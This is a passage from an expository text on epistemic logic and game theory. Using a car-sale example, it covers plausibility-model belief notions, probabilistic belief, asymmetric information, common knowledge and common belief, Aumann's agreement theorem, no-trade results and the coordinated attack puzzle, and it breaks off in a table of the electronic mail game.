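KD45 represents what Bob believes but not what he would believe if he found out he was wrong. His belief relation reaches only g, where there was no mix-up, so the model doesn't determine what he would think of the car if he heard about a mix-up.

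A plausibility order ranks the worlds in each of an agent's information cells. For any two worlds in a cell, the agent finds them equally plausible or finds one more plausible than the other. As in S5, the agent knows a proposition exactly when it is true at every world in the cell.

This example uses the worlds g and f again, along with the world l from the last section, where the garage mixed up the files but Ann's car happens to be sound. The letter m stands for "the garage mixed up the files". The report reads the same in all three worlds, so they form one cell. Bob heard a rattle on the test drive but ignored it because of the report. He finds g most plausible. If there was a mix-up, though, he thinks the rattle probably meant something, so he ranks f above l.

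```
     g       >       f       >       l
  s true          s false          s true
  m false         m true           m true
```

(Some authors write the order the other way round, with the more plausible world on the smaller side.) Four notions of belief can now be defined at a world w, where C is Bob's cell:

- Belief, B_b φ: φ is true in the most plausible worlds of C.
- Conditional belief, B_b^ψ φ: φ is true in the most plausible of the worlds in C where ψ is true.
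- Robust belief, RB_b φ: φ is true in every world of C that is at least as plausible as w. Many authors call this safe belief.
- Strong belief, SB_b φ: φ is true somewhere in C, and every world in C where φ is true is more plausible than every world in C where it is false.

| Formula | g | f | l |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | true | false | true |
| K_b s | false | false | false |
| K_b(s ∨ m) | true | true | true |
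| B_b s | true | true | true |
| B_b^m ¬s | true | true | true |
| RB_b s | true | false | false |
| SB_b s | false | false | false |
| SB_b ¬m | true | true | true |

Bob knows only that the car is sound or the garage made a mistake. He believes that the car is sound, because it is sound at g, the state he ranks highest. Supposing m rules out g and leaves f and l. He ranks f above l, so conditional on a mistake he believes that the car is faulty. A supposition can therefore remove a belief as well as add one, but it can never remove knowledge.

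Conditional belief concerns how things stood before Bob learned anything. Conditional on the statement "the car is faulty and Bob believes that it is sound", Bob believes that the statement was true, since it was true at f. If someone told him the statement, he would stop believing that the car is sound, and the statement would become false. For plain facts, as Aucher notes, what Bob believes conditional on a statement is the same as what he would believe after being told it. A later section covers the events in which agents learn something.

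Whether a belief is robust depends on which world is actual. At g, no other world is at least as plausible, so Bob's belief that the car is sound is robust. At l, his belief is true but not robust, because the car is faulty in f, which is more plausible than l. If Bob learned the truth about the files, he would give up his true belief that the car is sound. Robustness is one answer to the last section's question of what this lucky believer lacks. In *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (2008), Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets treat robust belief as a version of the philosopher Keith Lehrer's indefeasible knowledge, which is belief that no true information would overturn.

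Robust beliefs are always true because every world is at least as plausible as itself. They satisfy positive introspection but not negative introspection. For example, Bob's belief is not robust at world l, but he can't rule out world g, where it is robust, so he does not robustly believe that it isn't robust.

Baltag and Smets's models therefore contain two kinds of knowledge, and each avoids the collapse by failing a different principle. S5 knowledge satisfies 5 and KB but not FB, because Bob believes that the car is sound without believing that the report guarantees it. Robust belief satisfies KB and FB but not 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that belief in these models is the possibility of robust belief, which is Stalnaker's definition of belief if robust belief is taken as knowledge.

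A strong belief can be false, as Bob's strong belief that there was no mix-up is at f and l. The belief is strong because g outranks every world where it is false, so he will keep it until he learns something incompatible with it. His belief that the car is sound is more fragile. Hearing about a mix-up would change his mind, even though a mix-up is compatible with a sound car, as l shows. The persistence of strong beliefs is useful in analysing players who see an unexpected move. The ranking in the definition has to be strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic game theory requires only "at least as plausible", and on that wording an agent who ranks two worlds equally could strongly believe both a statement and its negation.

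The notions differ in what they can express, too. Conditional belief can be written with S5 knowledge and robust belief:

```
B_b^ψ φ   ↔   ( ¬K_b ¬ψ → ¬K_b ¬(ψ ∧ RB_b(ψ → φ)) )
```

Conditional belief can be defined using knowledge and robust belief. An agent believes φ given ψ when, if ψ is possible at all, there is a ψ-world such that φ holds in every equally or more plausible ψ-world. *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models* (2010) proves that the reverse is impossible, since no formula with only knowledge and conditional belief defines robust belief. Andersen, Bolander and colleagues (2015), in *Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief*, also rank the logic of robust belief as more expressive.

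### Belief as probability

Game theorists usually describe beliefs with probabilities. The closest match to KD45 is to say that an agent believes φ when she is certain of it, meaning that she gives it probability 1. If Bob gives g probability 1 and the other two worlds probability 0, he believes that the car is sound but does not know it, because his information does not rule out f. *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* shows that with one fixed probability assignment, KD45 is exactly the logic of certainty. An agent can be certain of something false only at worlds to which she gives probability 0. If every world has positive probability, certainty and knowledge coincide and the logic is S5.

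This account does not work when an agent learns something they had given probability 0. Bob cannot calculate the probability that the car is faulty given a mix-up, because he would have to divide by the probability of a mix-up, which for him is 0. One remedy is to take conditional probabilities as basic, so that Bob can give "faulty" probability 1 given a mix-up even though he gives the mix-up itself probability 0. *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision*, also by Baltag and Smets, does this and shows that the proof system for plausibility models is complete for these probabilistic models as well. *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) generalises further, to conditional plausibility measures, which need only satisfy a few minimal conditions and whose values need not be numbers.

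Probability 1 is also a demanding requirement for belief. If Bob is certain that the car is sound, he should be willing to pay almost 10 for it and to bet on its soundness at any odds. But people say they believe things that they would not bet on at any odds. One could instead say that an agent believes φ when its probability is at least some threshold, such as 0.9.

On the threshold view, someone can believe φ and believe ψ without believing "φ and ψ", which is impossible when belief is defined by an accessibility relation. Suppose Bob gives g, f and l the probabilities 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04. "The car is sound" then has probability 0.92, and "the car is faulty or there was no mix-up" has 0.96, so he believes both. Their conjunction is true only at g, so it has probability 0.88 and he does not believe it.

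The lottery example, due to Henry Kyburg (1961), turns this into a paradox. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.99 of losing. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one will win. These 101 beliefs can't all be true. If the agent combines them, she believes a contradiction, and if she doesn't, her beliefs are not closed under conjunction. Raising the threshold does not help, because the same problem arises for any threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

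Lenzen argues, and Aucher agrees, that the example conflates two attitudes. The agent thinks each ticket will probably lose, and is certain that one will win. Merely probable claims cannot always be combined with each other, but a certainty can be combined with either kind, because a conjunct with probability 1 does not lower the probability of the whole. This removes the contradiction, but it makes KD45 a logic of certainty, which excludes much of what people ordinarily call belief.

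A plausibility order avoids the paradox without requiring beliefs to have probability 1. If an agent ranks all 100 outcomes equally, every outcome is among the most plausible, so she doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose. But the order alone can't determine whether an agent should buy something. If Bob assigns the worlds probabilities 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04, his expected payoff from buying at 7 is 0.92 · 3 − 0.08 · 5 = 2.36. The probabilities 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 give the same order, but his expected payoff is then 0.61 · 3 − 0.39 · 5 = −0.12, so he shouldn't buy.

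## Asymmetric information between agents

The buyer and seller in a sale rarely know the same things. Information is asymmetric when some agents know, or wrongly believe, things that others do not.

### How information can be unequal

In the two-world model of the sale, Ann knows more than Bob. Her partition is finer than his, meaning that each of her cells lies inside one of his, so P_a(w) ⊆ P_b(w) at every world w. If Bob knows φ at w, then φ is true throughout his cell and therefore throughout hers, so she knows φ too. Conversely, if Ann knows every event that Bob knows, then at any world w she knows P_b(w), because he does, so her cell lies inside his.

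If Ann's partition is finer than Bob's, she knows more than he does about the car, and she also knows exactly what he knows and doesn't know. Suppose Bob knows ψ. By positive introspection he knows that he knows ψ, and Ann knows whatever he knows, so she knows that he knows ψ. If he does not know ψ, then by negative introspection he knows that he does not, so Ann knows this too. The same argument applies to any agent with the finer partition, so giving a car seller one is a strong assumption.

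Often each agent knows something that the other does not. For example, Ann knows whether the car is sound, and Bob knows how much money he has. The same is true of the two processors in the section on knowledge, which read different variables. In these cases neither agent's partition is finer than the other's, and if the agents pooled their information, they could rule out every world outside the overlap of their cells.

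Agents can also know the same facts about the world and differ only in what they know about each other's knowledge. Ann and Bob may both know that Ann's car is sound. Bob knows that Ann knows this, because it is her car, but Ann does not know whether Bob knows.

Nobody is mistaken in these cases. But Ann may also be sure that Bob knows nothing about the car when in fact he has a mechanic's report on it.

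### A secret inspection

In the three-world model of the sale, Ann could suspect that the car was sound and that Bob had secretly had it inspected. The model needs a fourth world to allow for a secret inspection of a faulty car as well. Let i stand for "Bob has had the car inspected", and suppose that an inspection always reveals whether the car is sound. The atoms s and i then give four worlds: SI (sound, inspected), SN (sound, not inspected), FI (faulty, inspected) and FN (faulty, not inspected).

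```
   SI ————— a ————— SN
                     |
                     b
                     |
   FI ————— a ————— FN
```

Ann knows the condition of her car but not whether an inspection took place, so her cells are {SI, SN} and {FI, FN}. Bob knows whether he sent a mechanic, and if he did, he knows the result. His cells are {SI}, {FI} and {SN, FN}. (A later section derives this model from the two-world one by treating the inspection as an event that only Bob observes.)

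Let SI be the actual world. The car is sound at both worlds in Ann's cell, so she knows that it is sound. Bob considers only SI possible, so he knows it too. But Ann does not know whether Bob knows it, because he does at SI and doesn't at SN. In symbols, ¬K_a K_b s and ¬K_a ¬K_b s are both true at SI. Since SI is the only world Bob considers possible, he knows both of these things:

```
K_b(¬K_a K_b s ∧ ¬K_a ¬K_b s)
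```

Neither partition is finer than the other, because Ann's cell {SI, SN} does not lie inside any of Bob's cells and his cell {SN, FN} does not lie inside any of hers. At SI, Bob's cell lies inside Ann's, so he knows everything she knows and also knows about the inspection. At SN, only Ann knows that the car is sound, and only Bob knows that nobody has inspected it. For Bob's partition to be finer, his cell would have to lie inside Ann's at every world, but it does so only where he paid for a mechanic.

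If we remove the atom i from the language but keep the same partitions, SI and SN agree on every plain fact and differ only in what Bob knows. At SI, Ann and Bob then know the same plain facts and differ only in what they know about each other. With i in the language, Bob knows a plain fact that Ann doesn't. So the same situation can be classified differently depending on what the modeller chose to call a fact.

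Although Ann knows everything about the car, her best price depends on what she thinks Bob knows. Suppose she can name any price for her sound car, and that without an inspection Bob gives even odds that it is sound. (He might infer something from the price itself, which a later section covers.) The car is then worth (10 + 2)/2 = 6 to him on average. At a price of 5.50 he buys with or without an inspection, and Ann gains 0.50. At a price of 9 he buys only if he knows that the car is sound, in which case she gains 4. If she thinks the probability that he has inspected the car is r, her expected gain from asking 9 is 4r, which is more than 0.50 when r is above 1/8.

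### When Ann is wrong about Bob

Now suppose there was an inspection but Ann is sure there wasn't. A partition can't represent this, because the cell of SI has to contain SI. A KD45 belief relation can, because it doesn't have to link SI to itself. Bob's relation is unchanged, while Ann's relation leads from both sound worlds to SN and from both faulty worlds to FN.

```
   SI ————— a ————▶ SN
                     |
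                     b
                     |
   FI ————— a ————▶ FN
```

Ann has a loop at SN and at FN but none at SI or FI. At SI she correctly believes that the car is sound. She also wrongly believes that Bob can't tell whether it is, because at SN he can't. Bob believes exactly what is true at SI, so he is aware of her mistake. The table compares the two models, where "sure" means knowledge in the partition model and belief in the KD45 model.

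| At SI | Ann is uncertain (partitions) | Ann is mistaken (KD45) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is sure that the car is sound | yes | yes |
| Bob is sure that the car is sound | yes | yes |
| Ann is sure that Bob is sure of it | no | no |
| Ann is sure that Bob is not sure of it | no | yes |
| Bob is sure that Ann has no opinion on whether he is sure | yes | no |
| Bob is sure that Ann is wrong about him | no | yes |

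From SN, neither agent's relation leads to any world except SN and FN. Those two worlds form the original model of the sale, so Ann believes that she is in that simpler situation. She believes that Bob also believes nobody has inspected the car, that he believes she believes this, and so on without end. Many of these beliefs about Bob are false because she missed the mechanic's visit.

The mistake can cost her more than uncertainty would. With r = 0 she asks for 5.50, and Bob gets a car worth 10 to him. If she had thought there was even a one-in-seven chance of an inspection, she would have asked for 9 and got it.

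Like the KD45 model of Bob and the garage, this model does not determine what Ann would believe if she found out that she was wrong. If we return to the partition model and rank SN above SI and FN above FI for her, she has the same false beliefs, but SI is still in her cell when Bob shows her the mechanic's report.

### What a list of worlds takes for granted

Ann does not notice the mechanic's van in her drive at any of the four worlds, and at every world she does not know whether an inspection took place. Bob therefore knows this about her at every world, so Ann knows that he knows it, and so on. Any formula that is true at every world of a model is common knowledge there, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. It is also common knowledge in this model that mechanics never make mistakes and that Ann knows the condition of her own car. These claims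 do not follow from the logic alone, though the story may support them.

In *Substantive assumptions in interaction*, Roy and Pacuit (2013) use "substantive assumptions" to mean contingent assumptions about what players know and believe about each other's choices and information. Some common knowledge in a model is not substantive in this sense. For example, agents in every Kripke model know whatever follows from what they know, and adding worlds can't change this.

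A coordination game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how easily a substantive assumption gets in. Ann chooses u or d and Bob chooses l or r, with these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Bob: l | Bob: r |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: u | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: d | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann and Bob have each chosen one of two actions, and neither has seen the other's choice. The obvious model is a grid with one world per outcome. Ann's cells are the rows, because she knows only her own choice, and Bob's are the columns. Each column contains one outcome where Ann chose u and one where she chose d, so Bob doesn't know her choice at any world. This fits the story. But because it is true at all four worlds, the model also implies that Ann knows he doesn't know, which the story doesn't guarantee. Bob may know her habits well enough to be certain of what she did, and she may suspect this.

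We can model this suspicion as we did in the sale, by adding a world. This fifth world also has the outcome (u, l), but in it Bob knows that Ann chose u, because his cell there contains only that world. Ann cannot distinguish it from the two other worlds where she chose u. At the original (u, l) world, Bob still doesn't know what Ann chose, but Ann no longer knows that he doesn't know.

The extra world affects what Ann should do. Choosing u is better for her than d if she gives l a probability above 1/4, and if Bob knows that she chose u, he will certainly want to choose l. So u becomes safer for her the more she suspects that Bob can tell what she chose.

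The five-world model also makes the substantive assumption that Bob always knows that Ann doesn't know he chose l, since she doesn't know it at any of the five worlds. Adding a sixth world could remove this assumption, but no finite model can include every pattern of knowledge about knowledge, and in any finite model it is common knowledge that the missing patterns do not occur.

Artemov (2016), in *Knowing the Model*, makes the hidden assumption precise. He treats a world as a complete and consistent list of formulas, including formulas about what agents know. With one agent and one atom p, there are four such worlds: she knows that p is true, p is true but she doesn't know it, p is false but she doesn't know it, or she knows that p is false. Suppose we keep only the two worlds where p is true. At one of them she does not know p, even though p is true at every remaining world. These two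 worlds cannot form a Kripke model, because the truth clause for K would make her know p at both. Artemov proves that, in general, the worlds satisfying a set of assumptions form a Kripke model exactly when the assumptions imply that they are common knowledge.

Artemov's main example is a coin toss with dangerously high stakes. Bob knows about the stakes, and Ann has never thought about them. If the stakes are high at every world, a Kripke model makes Ann know that they are. If we add worlds with low stakes, she becomes someone who wonders about the stakes and might buy insurance, which is a different story. Artemov therefore builds the larger model, reads off what each agent knows at the high-stakes worlds, and then deletes the low-stakes worlds without changing what anyone knows. Bob then knows the whole model and Ann knows only part of it. (Unawareness has a section of its own later.)

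The standard solution to a well-known puzzle relies on the same assumption. In the puzzle, two children with muddy foreheads can each see the other's forehead but not their own. The story specifies only what each child sees, but *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) points out that the standard solution replaces it with a four-world model and assumes that this model is common knowledge.

Agents who both know the model can still know different things, because Ann can know the cells of Bob's information partition without knowing which one he is in. Fukuda (2021), in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model*, works out the consequences of a stronger requirement, that whenever one agent knows something, all the others know that they know it. If Bob knows φ, Ann then knows that he knows φ. Whatever he knows is true, so she can conclude φ and knows it too.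 The same argument applies with Ann and Bob swapped, so they know exactly the same things.

The argument uses axiom T, so it does not apply to belief. Ann can be certain that the car is sound and Bob certain that it is faulty, even when each is fully aware of the other's opinion. Fukuda also shows that one standard result about rational players, which a later section covers, holds without anyone being certain of the whole model. Each player only has to be certain of her own beliefs and strategy.

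### Universal models

A modeller could try to include every possible pattern of beliefs from the start, instead of adding worlds one at a time. A universal model is one into which every other model of the same plain facts can be mapped without changing the facts or the agents' beliefs.

For probabilistic beliefs, the construction proceeds level by level. Suppose that in the four-world model the probability of an inspection is 1/4 whatever the car's condition. At SI, Ann's first-order belief, which concerns only the car, is that it is sound with probability 1. Her second-order belief jointly concerns the car and Bob's first-order belief. She assigns probability 1/4 to the car being sound and Bob being certain of it, and 3/4 to the car being sound and Bob giving that a probability of 1/2. Her third-order belief also covers what Bob believes about her beliefs, and the levels continue without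 end. The levels must be coherent, meaning that each agrees with the lower ones on whatever both cover. Game theorists use a single label, called a type, for the whole hierarchy, and the universal model contains every coherent hierarchy.

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that such a model exists. Their proof depended on topological assumptions about the sets of worlds. Heifetz and Samet showed in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (1998) that the result holds without those assumptions.

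*Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) proves that no universal model of knowledge exists when there are at least two agents and at least two possible states of the plain facts. The paper defines a model's rank as the length at which extending a description of the agents' knowledge stops distinguishing more worlds. A model can be mapped only into models of equal or higher rank. The paper constructs models of every rank, including infinite ranks, so for any candidate universal model there is another model of higher rank that cannot be mapped into it.

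The difference comes from the continuity of probability. Suppose Bob knows that the car had finitely many previous owners but has no idea how many, so he knows no upper bound. Probabilities cannot represent this complete ignorance, because if he is certain that the number is finite, the probabilities he gives to "at most one", "at most two" and so on must rise towards 1. Probabilistic beliefs at all finite levels therefore determine what an agent believes about the limit, whereas knowledge at all finite levels can leave a further question open, and answering that question can lead to others.

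The problem is less severe if we care only about what formulas can express, because every formula is finite. The complete and consistent lists of formulas form a Kripke model, called the canonical model, with a world for every pattern of knowledge that formulas can describe. Aumann argued that the natural partitions of this model are necessarily common knowledge among the agents. But Heifetz shows in *How canonical is the canonical model?* that many other families of partitions, as many as there are sets of real numbers, fit exactly the same formulas. The canonical model therefore does not guarantee that the modeller's chosen family is common knowledge, and Heifetz calls taking it to be so "an informal but meaningful meta-assumption".

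In a complete model, each possible conjecture about Bob's type is held by some type of Ann, and each possible conjecture about Ann's type is held by some type of Bob. If a conjecture can be any set of types, no such model exists except in trivial cases. A set always has more subsets than members, so Ann would need more types than Bob, and Bob would need more types than Ann.

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler proved in 2006 that completeness remains impossible when conjectures include everything definable in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"). Their proof builds on a paradox. Call an agent's strongest belief, the one that implies all her others, her assumption, and consider this sentence:

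> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Let C be the assumption that the sentence ascribes to Bob, "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". If C is true, then by positive introspection Ann believes C. She also believes that C is Bob's assumption, so she believes that his assumption is right, which makes C false. If C is false, then by negative introspection she believes that C is false, and therefore that Bob's assumption is wrong, which makes C true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a complete model exists if one allows only topologically well-behaved conjectures. A universal model can be incomplete. Meier constructed a universal model for a different class of models, which combine knowledge with belief, and Pintér (2013), in *On the completeness of the universal knowledge-belief space*, shows that it is not complete.

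Where universal models exist, they are too large to work with. *Data as Commodity* (2025), on the pricing of information, calls the universal belief space the correct general answer but useless for computation. Ann's first-order belief about the car is one number between 0 and 1, but her second-order belief is already a probability distribution over a continuum. A universal model also starts from a fixed list of atoms. If the list contains only s, no world in the model represents Bob wondering whether the manufacturer has recalled the car.

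It is sometimes right to leave beliefs out of a model. Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg, whom the encyclopedia quotes, point out that history and convention lead players to rule out certain beliefs, and that a small model can represent such a situation. If Ann and Bob live on an island where everyone knows that there is no mechanic, the two-world model is the right one.

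## Common knowledge, agreement and coordination

At SI in the inspection model, Ann and Bob both know that the car is sound, but Ann doesn't know that Bob knows it. Whether the pair knows that the car is sound therefore depends on how we define group knowledge.

### Distributed, mutual and common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arrange the possible answers in a hierarchy, from weak to strong. Three of them matter most. For a group G:

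- Distributed knowledge, D_G φ: someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ.
- Mutual knowledge, E_G φ: every member knows φ.
- Common knowledge, C_G φ: every member knows φ, every member knows that every member knows φ, and so on without end.

```
C_G φ   =   E_G φ  ∧  E_G E_G φ  ∧  E_G E_G E_G φ  ∧  …
```

E_G φ is true at a world when φ is true at every world that some member of G considers possible. E_G E_G φ is true when φ is true at every world reachable in two steps, each along any member's relation. C_G φ is true when φ is true at every world reachable in any finite number of such steps. Distributed knowledge of φ requires φ to be true only at the worlds that all members consider possible.

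The inspection model shows the difference at SN, where the car is sound and nobody has inspected it. Ann's cell there is {SI, SN} and Bob's is {SN, FN}.

| Kind of knowledge | Worlds where φ has to be true | Those worlds at SN |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed | the overlap of the members' cells | SN |
| Mutual | all the members' cells together | SI, SN, FN |
| Common | every reachable world | SI, SN, FN, FI |

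At SN, Ann and Bob have distributed knowledge that the car is sound and uninspected, since Ann knows that it is sound and Bob knows that it is uninspected. Only what is true at all four worlds is common knowledge. At SI, "the car is sound" is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, because Ann's relation leads from SI to SN and Bob's leads from SN to FN, where the car is faulty.

The group operators can also apply to one another. Shi (2025), in *Logic of (Common or Distributed)\* Knowledge*, describes two card partners who have both seen one card while their opponent holds another. The opponent then looks at the partners' card, and each partner looks at the opponent's. Everyone sees who looks, but not what they see. In Shi's logic, one can prove that the partners now have common knowledge of everything the opponent knows.

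An endless conjunction is not a formula, because formulas are finite. Logicians therefore add C_G as an operator of its own and describe it with an axiom and a rule (here without the subscript):

```
Fixed point    C φ  ↔  E(φ ∧ C φ)
Induction      from  φ → E(φ ∧ ψ)  infer  φ → C ψ
```

The fixed-point axiom implies that whenever something is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so nobody can acquire common knowledge before the others do.

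The axiom alone does not define C uniquely. A contradiction also satisfies X ↔ E(φ ∧ X), since nobody ever knows a contradiction. The induction rule selects the weakest solution. If φ guarantees that everyone knows both φ and ψ, then φ and ψ are true one step away. Since φ is true there, both are also true two steps away, and so on along every chain.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in 1967, and David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in *Convention* (1969). Lewis needed the concept to explain how people coordinate. For example, if two spouses lose each other in a department store, each should go where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects them to go, and so on.

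### Common belief

Common belief is defined like common knowledge, with "believes" in place of "knows", and its truth clause uses chains of one or more steps along the belief relations. If every agent's knowledge obeys S5, so does common knowledge, because every chain can then be followed in reverse. Belief relations may run in only one direction, so common belief can lack negative introspection even when every agent's belief has it.

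In the KD45 version of the inspection model, Ann believes at SI that she is at SN, where it is common belief that nobody has inspected the car. At SI this is not common belief, because Bob knows about the inspection. But Ann believes that it is, so Ann and Bob have no common belief that it isn't. Common belief therefore violates axiom 5, negative introspection.

Axioms D and 4 survive, and a natural guess is that the logic of common belief is simply KD4. Ågotnes (2025), in *Common Belief Revisited*, shows that it is stronger, and settles a question that the logician Andreas Herzig had raised. One further principle was already known:

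```
C(C φ → φ)
```

Agents commonly believe that their common beliefs are true, just as each agent believes that their own beliefs are true. Both hold because every world that an agent's KD45 relation reaches is accessible from itself under that relation, so anything that the agent believes there, or that is common belief there, is also true there.

Herzig had conjectured that nothing else was missing. Ågotnes found another axiom, and it depends on the number of agents. Write ⟨C⟩φ for ¬C¬φ, which means that φ is true at some reachable world. For two agents the axiom is:

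```
⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨C⟩ψ ∧ ⟨C⟩χ  →  ⟨C⟩( (⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨C⟩ψ) ∨ (⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨C⟩χ) ∨ (⟨C⟩ψ ∧ ⟨C⟩χ) )
```

For two agents whose relations are Euclidean, one axiom is that if three statements are each true at some reachable world, then some reachable world leads to two of them. A chain of worlds leads to each statement, and since there are two agents, two of the three chains must start with the same agent, say Ann. Because Ann's relation is Euclidean, the first world on one of these chains leads to the first world on the other, and so to both statements. With three agents, each chain can start with a different agent, so the axiom fails and a weaker one about four statements replaces it.

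For any fixed number of agents from two upwards, KD4, C(Cφ → φ) and an additional axiom that depends on the number of agents give a complete logic of common belief. Some formulas are valid for two agents but not for three, even though the language has no names for agents. If the number of agents can be any finite number, the additional axiom is not needed.

### The agreement theorem

A prior is the probability an agent assigns to an event before learning anything, and a posterior is the probability she assigns after learning which cell she is in. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two have quite different information and neither reveals it.

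To prove this, let M be the set of worlds reachable from the actual one, and let E be the event. M is made up of whole cells of Ann's partition, because a chain that reaches one world in a cell can reach the rest with one more step. Ann's posterior is common knowledge, so it is the same number, q, in all of these cells. Under the prior, E therefore has probability q given each cell, and so probability q given M. M is also made up of whole cells of Bob's partition, so if his posterior is r in all of them, E has probability r given M, and q = r.

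Mutual knowledge of the posteriors is not enough. Aumann's example has four worlds with equal prior probability, and the actual world is 1.

```
Ann's cells    {1, 2}   {3, 4}
Bob's cells    {1, 2, 3}   {4}
E = {1, 4}
```

Ann's cell {1, 2} contains one E-world out of two, so her posterior is 1/2. Bob's cell {1, 2, 3} contains one out of three, so his posterior is 1/3. Ann knows Bob's posterior, because it is 1/3 at both worlds she considers possible. Bob knows hers, because it is 1/2 at every world. But he can't rule out world 3, where Ann would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1. His posterior is therefore not common knowledge, and they can continue to disagree.

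They can't do so if they announce their figures in turn, with everyone hearing and remembering each one.

| Announcement | What it rules out | Ann's posterior | Bob's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Ann: "1/2" | nothing, as she would say this at any world | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Bob: "1/3" | world 4, where he would say 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Ann: "1/2" | world 3, where she would now say 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

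Bob learned nothing from Ann's first announcement, but when she repeats it, he learns that the world is not 3. If it were 3, she would have learned this from his announcement and announced 0 instead.

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that exchanges of this kind lead to agreement, but the agreement need not be well informed. If Ann and Bob each toss a coin in private, and E is the event that the coins match, each gives E probability 1/2 however their own coin landed. This is common knowledge, so neither learns anything when the other announces that probability, even though they have distributed knowledge of whether the coins match.

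Lehrer and Samet, in *Agreeing to agree*, characterise the events on which such agreement is possible for given partitions and some common prior. For an event E, there must be a non-empty finite set F of worlds at which it is common knowledge that neither agent can tell whether E occurred. This must still hold after F becomes common knowledge. In the coin case, the set of all four outcomes meets both conditions.

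*Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* also describes non-probabilistic versions of the theorem for like-minded agents. Roughly, if one such agent knows that another is at least as well informed as she is, and knows what the other has decided, she makes the same decision. Like-minded agents can't have common knowledge that their decisions differ.

People who respect each other's opinions sometimes openly disagree, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in those cases, and Aumann considers which. He bases the common prior on John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had the same information have no rational ground for different probabilities. Aumann concedes that open disagreement is evidence against this view, but says it is not conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic bias in handling evidence.

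The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds neither explanation convincing in general. Attributing every lasting disagreement to a failure of common knowledge seems ad hoc, and Harsanyi's argument for common priors is close to circular. These doubts don't affect the theorem itself, but they make it a poor guide to what two people who keep disagreeing should conclude about each other.

### Why a willing partner is bad news

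Suppose that before any announcements, Bob offers Ann a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if E is true. Ann gives E probability 1/2 and expects to gain 0.10. Bob gives it 1/3 and expects to gain about 0.07. Given their own information, both want the deal, although any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

The deal falls through if Ann and Bob consider what each other's willingness to trade implies. Bob would not sell at world 4, so his offer rules that world out. If the world were 3, Ann would then know that E was false and refuse, so her acceptance rules out 3 as well. Bob's posterior for E rises to 1/2, so he would lose 0.10 on average by selling at 0.40, and he withdraws the offer.

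If both sides have the same prior, it can't be common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet. Ann would expect a gain in each of her cells within M, and so on average over M. Bob would too, which is impossible because their gains always add up to zero. In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published the best-known result of this kind, which covers trade in general and rules out purely speculative trade among such agents. Because people do speculate, the result is mainly useful as a test for theories of markets. A theory that predicts speculation has to include different priors, mistakes, or traders with some other reason to trade.

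The result does not rule out Ann selling her car to Bob. He values a car of either kind more than she does, so a sale can benefit both of them.

### The coordinated attack

The agreement theorem shows what follows from common knowledge. In 1978, Jim Gray introduced a computer science puzzle about how agents could attain it.

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals, A and B, can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured on any trip. Neither will attack unless sure the other will too. A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know this, so B sends back a confirmation. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and A won't attack without it, so B needs a confirmation of the confirmation.

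Halpern and Moses prove by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack that no number is enough to coordinate it. If none is delivered, B knows nothing of the plan. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the receiver must attack even if the message does not arrive. Then k messages are enough, which is a contradiction.

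In the coordinated attack puzzle, the generals can attack only if the attack is common knowledge, and unreliable messages can't make it so. If both generals attack, each knows that he is attacking and that the plan never lets one attack alone, so each knows that both are attacking. By the induction rule, the attack is then common knowledge. Now let world d be the one where d messages get through and the next one does not. The sender of message d can't tell world d from world d − 1, because he receives no reply in either. A chain therefore leads from any world down to world 0, where B has heard nothing and stays in camp, so the attack is never common knowledge. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* attributes the impossibility of a coordinated attack to the combination of these two facts.

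Halpern and Moses argue that, even when no messages are lost, agents can attain common knowledge only if they can act at precisely the same moment, which practical networks of computers do not allow. They therefore study weaker substitutes, in which everyone comes to know something within a fixed delay, or eventually. They also conclude that a system can safely act as if it had common knowledge when nothing its processors will ever encounter contradicts that assumption.

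### The electronic mail game

The generals require certainty, which real people rarely do. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, therefore turned the puzzle into a game with payoffs and probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the payoffs to the two players, Ann and Bob, depend on which of two situations holds, and only Ann knows which one it is.

| Ann's and Bob's choices | Situation 1 (probability 0.51) | Situation 2 (probability 0.49) |
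|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
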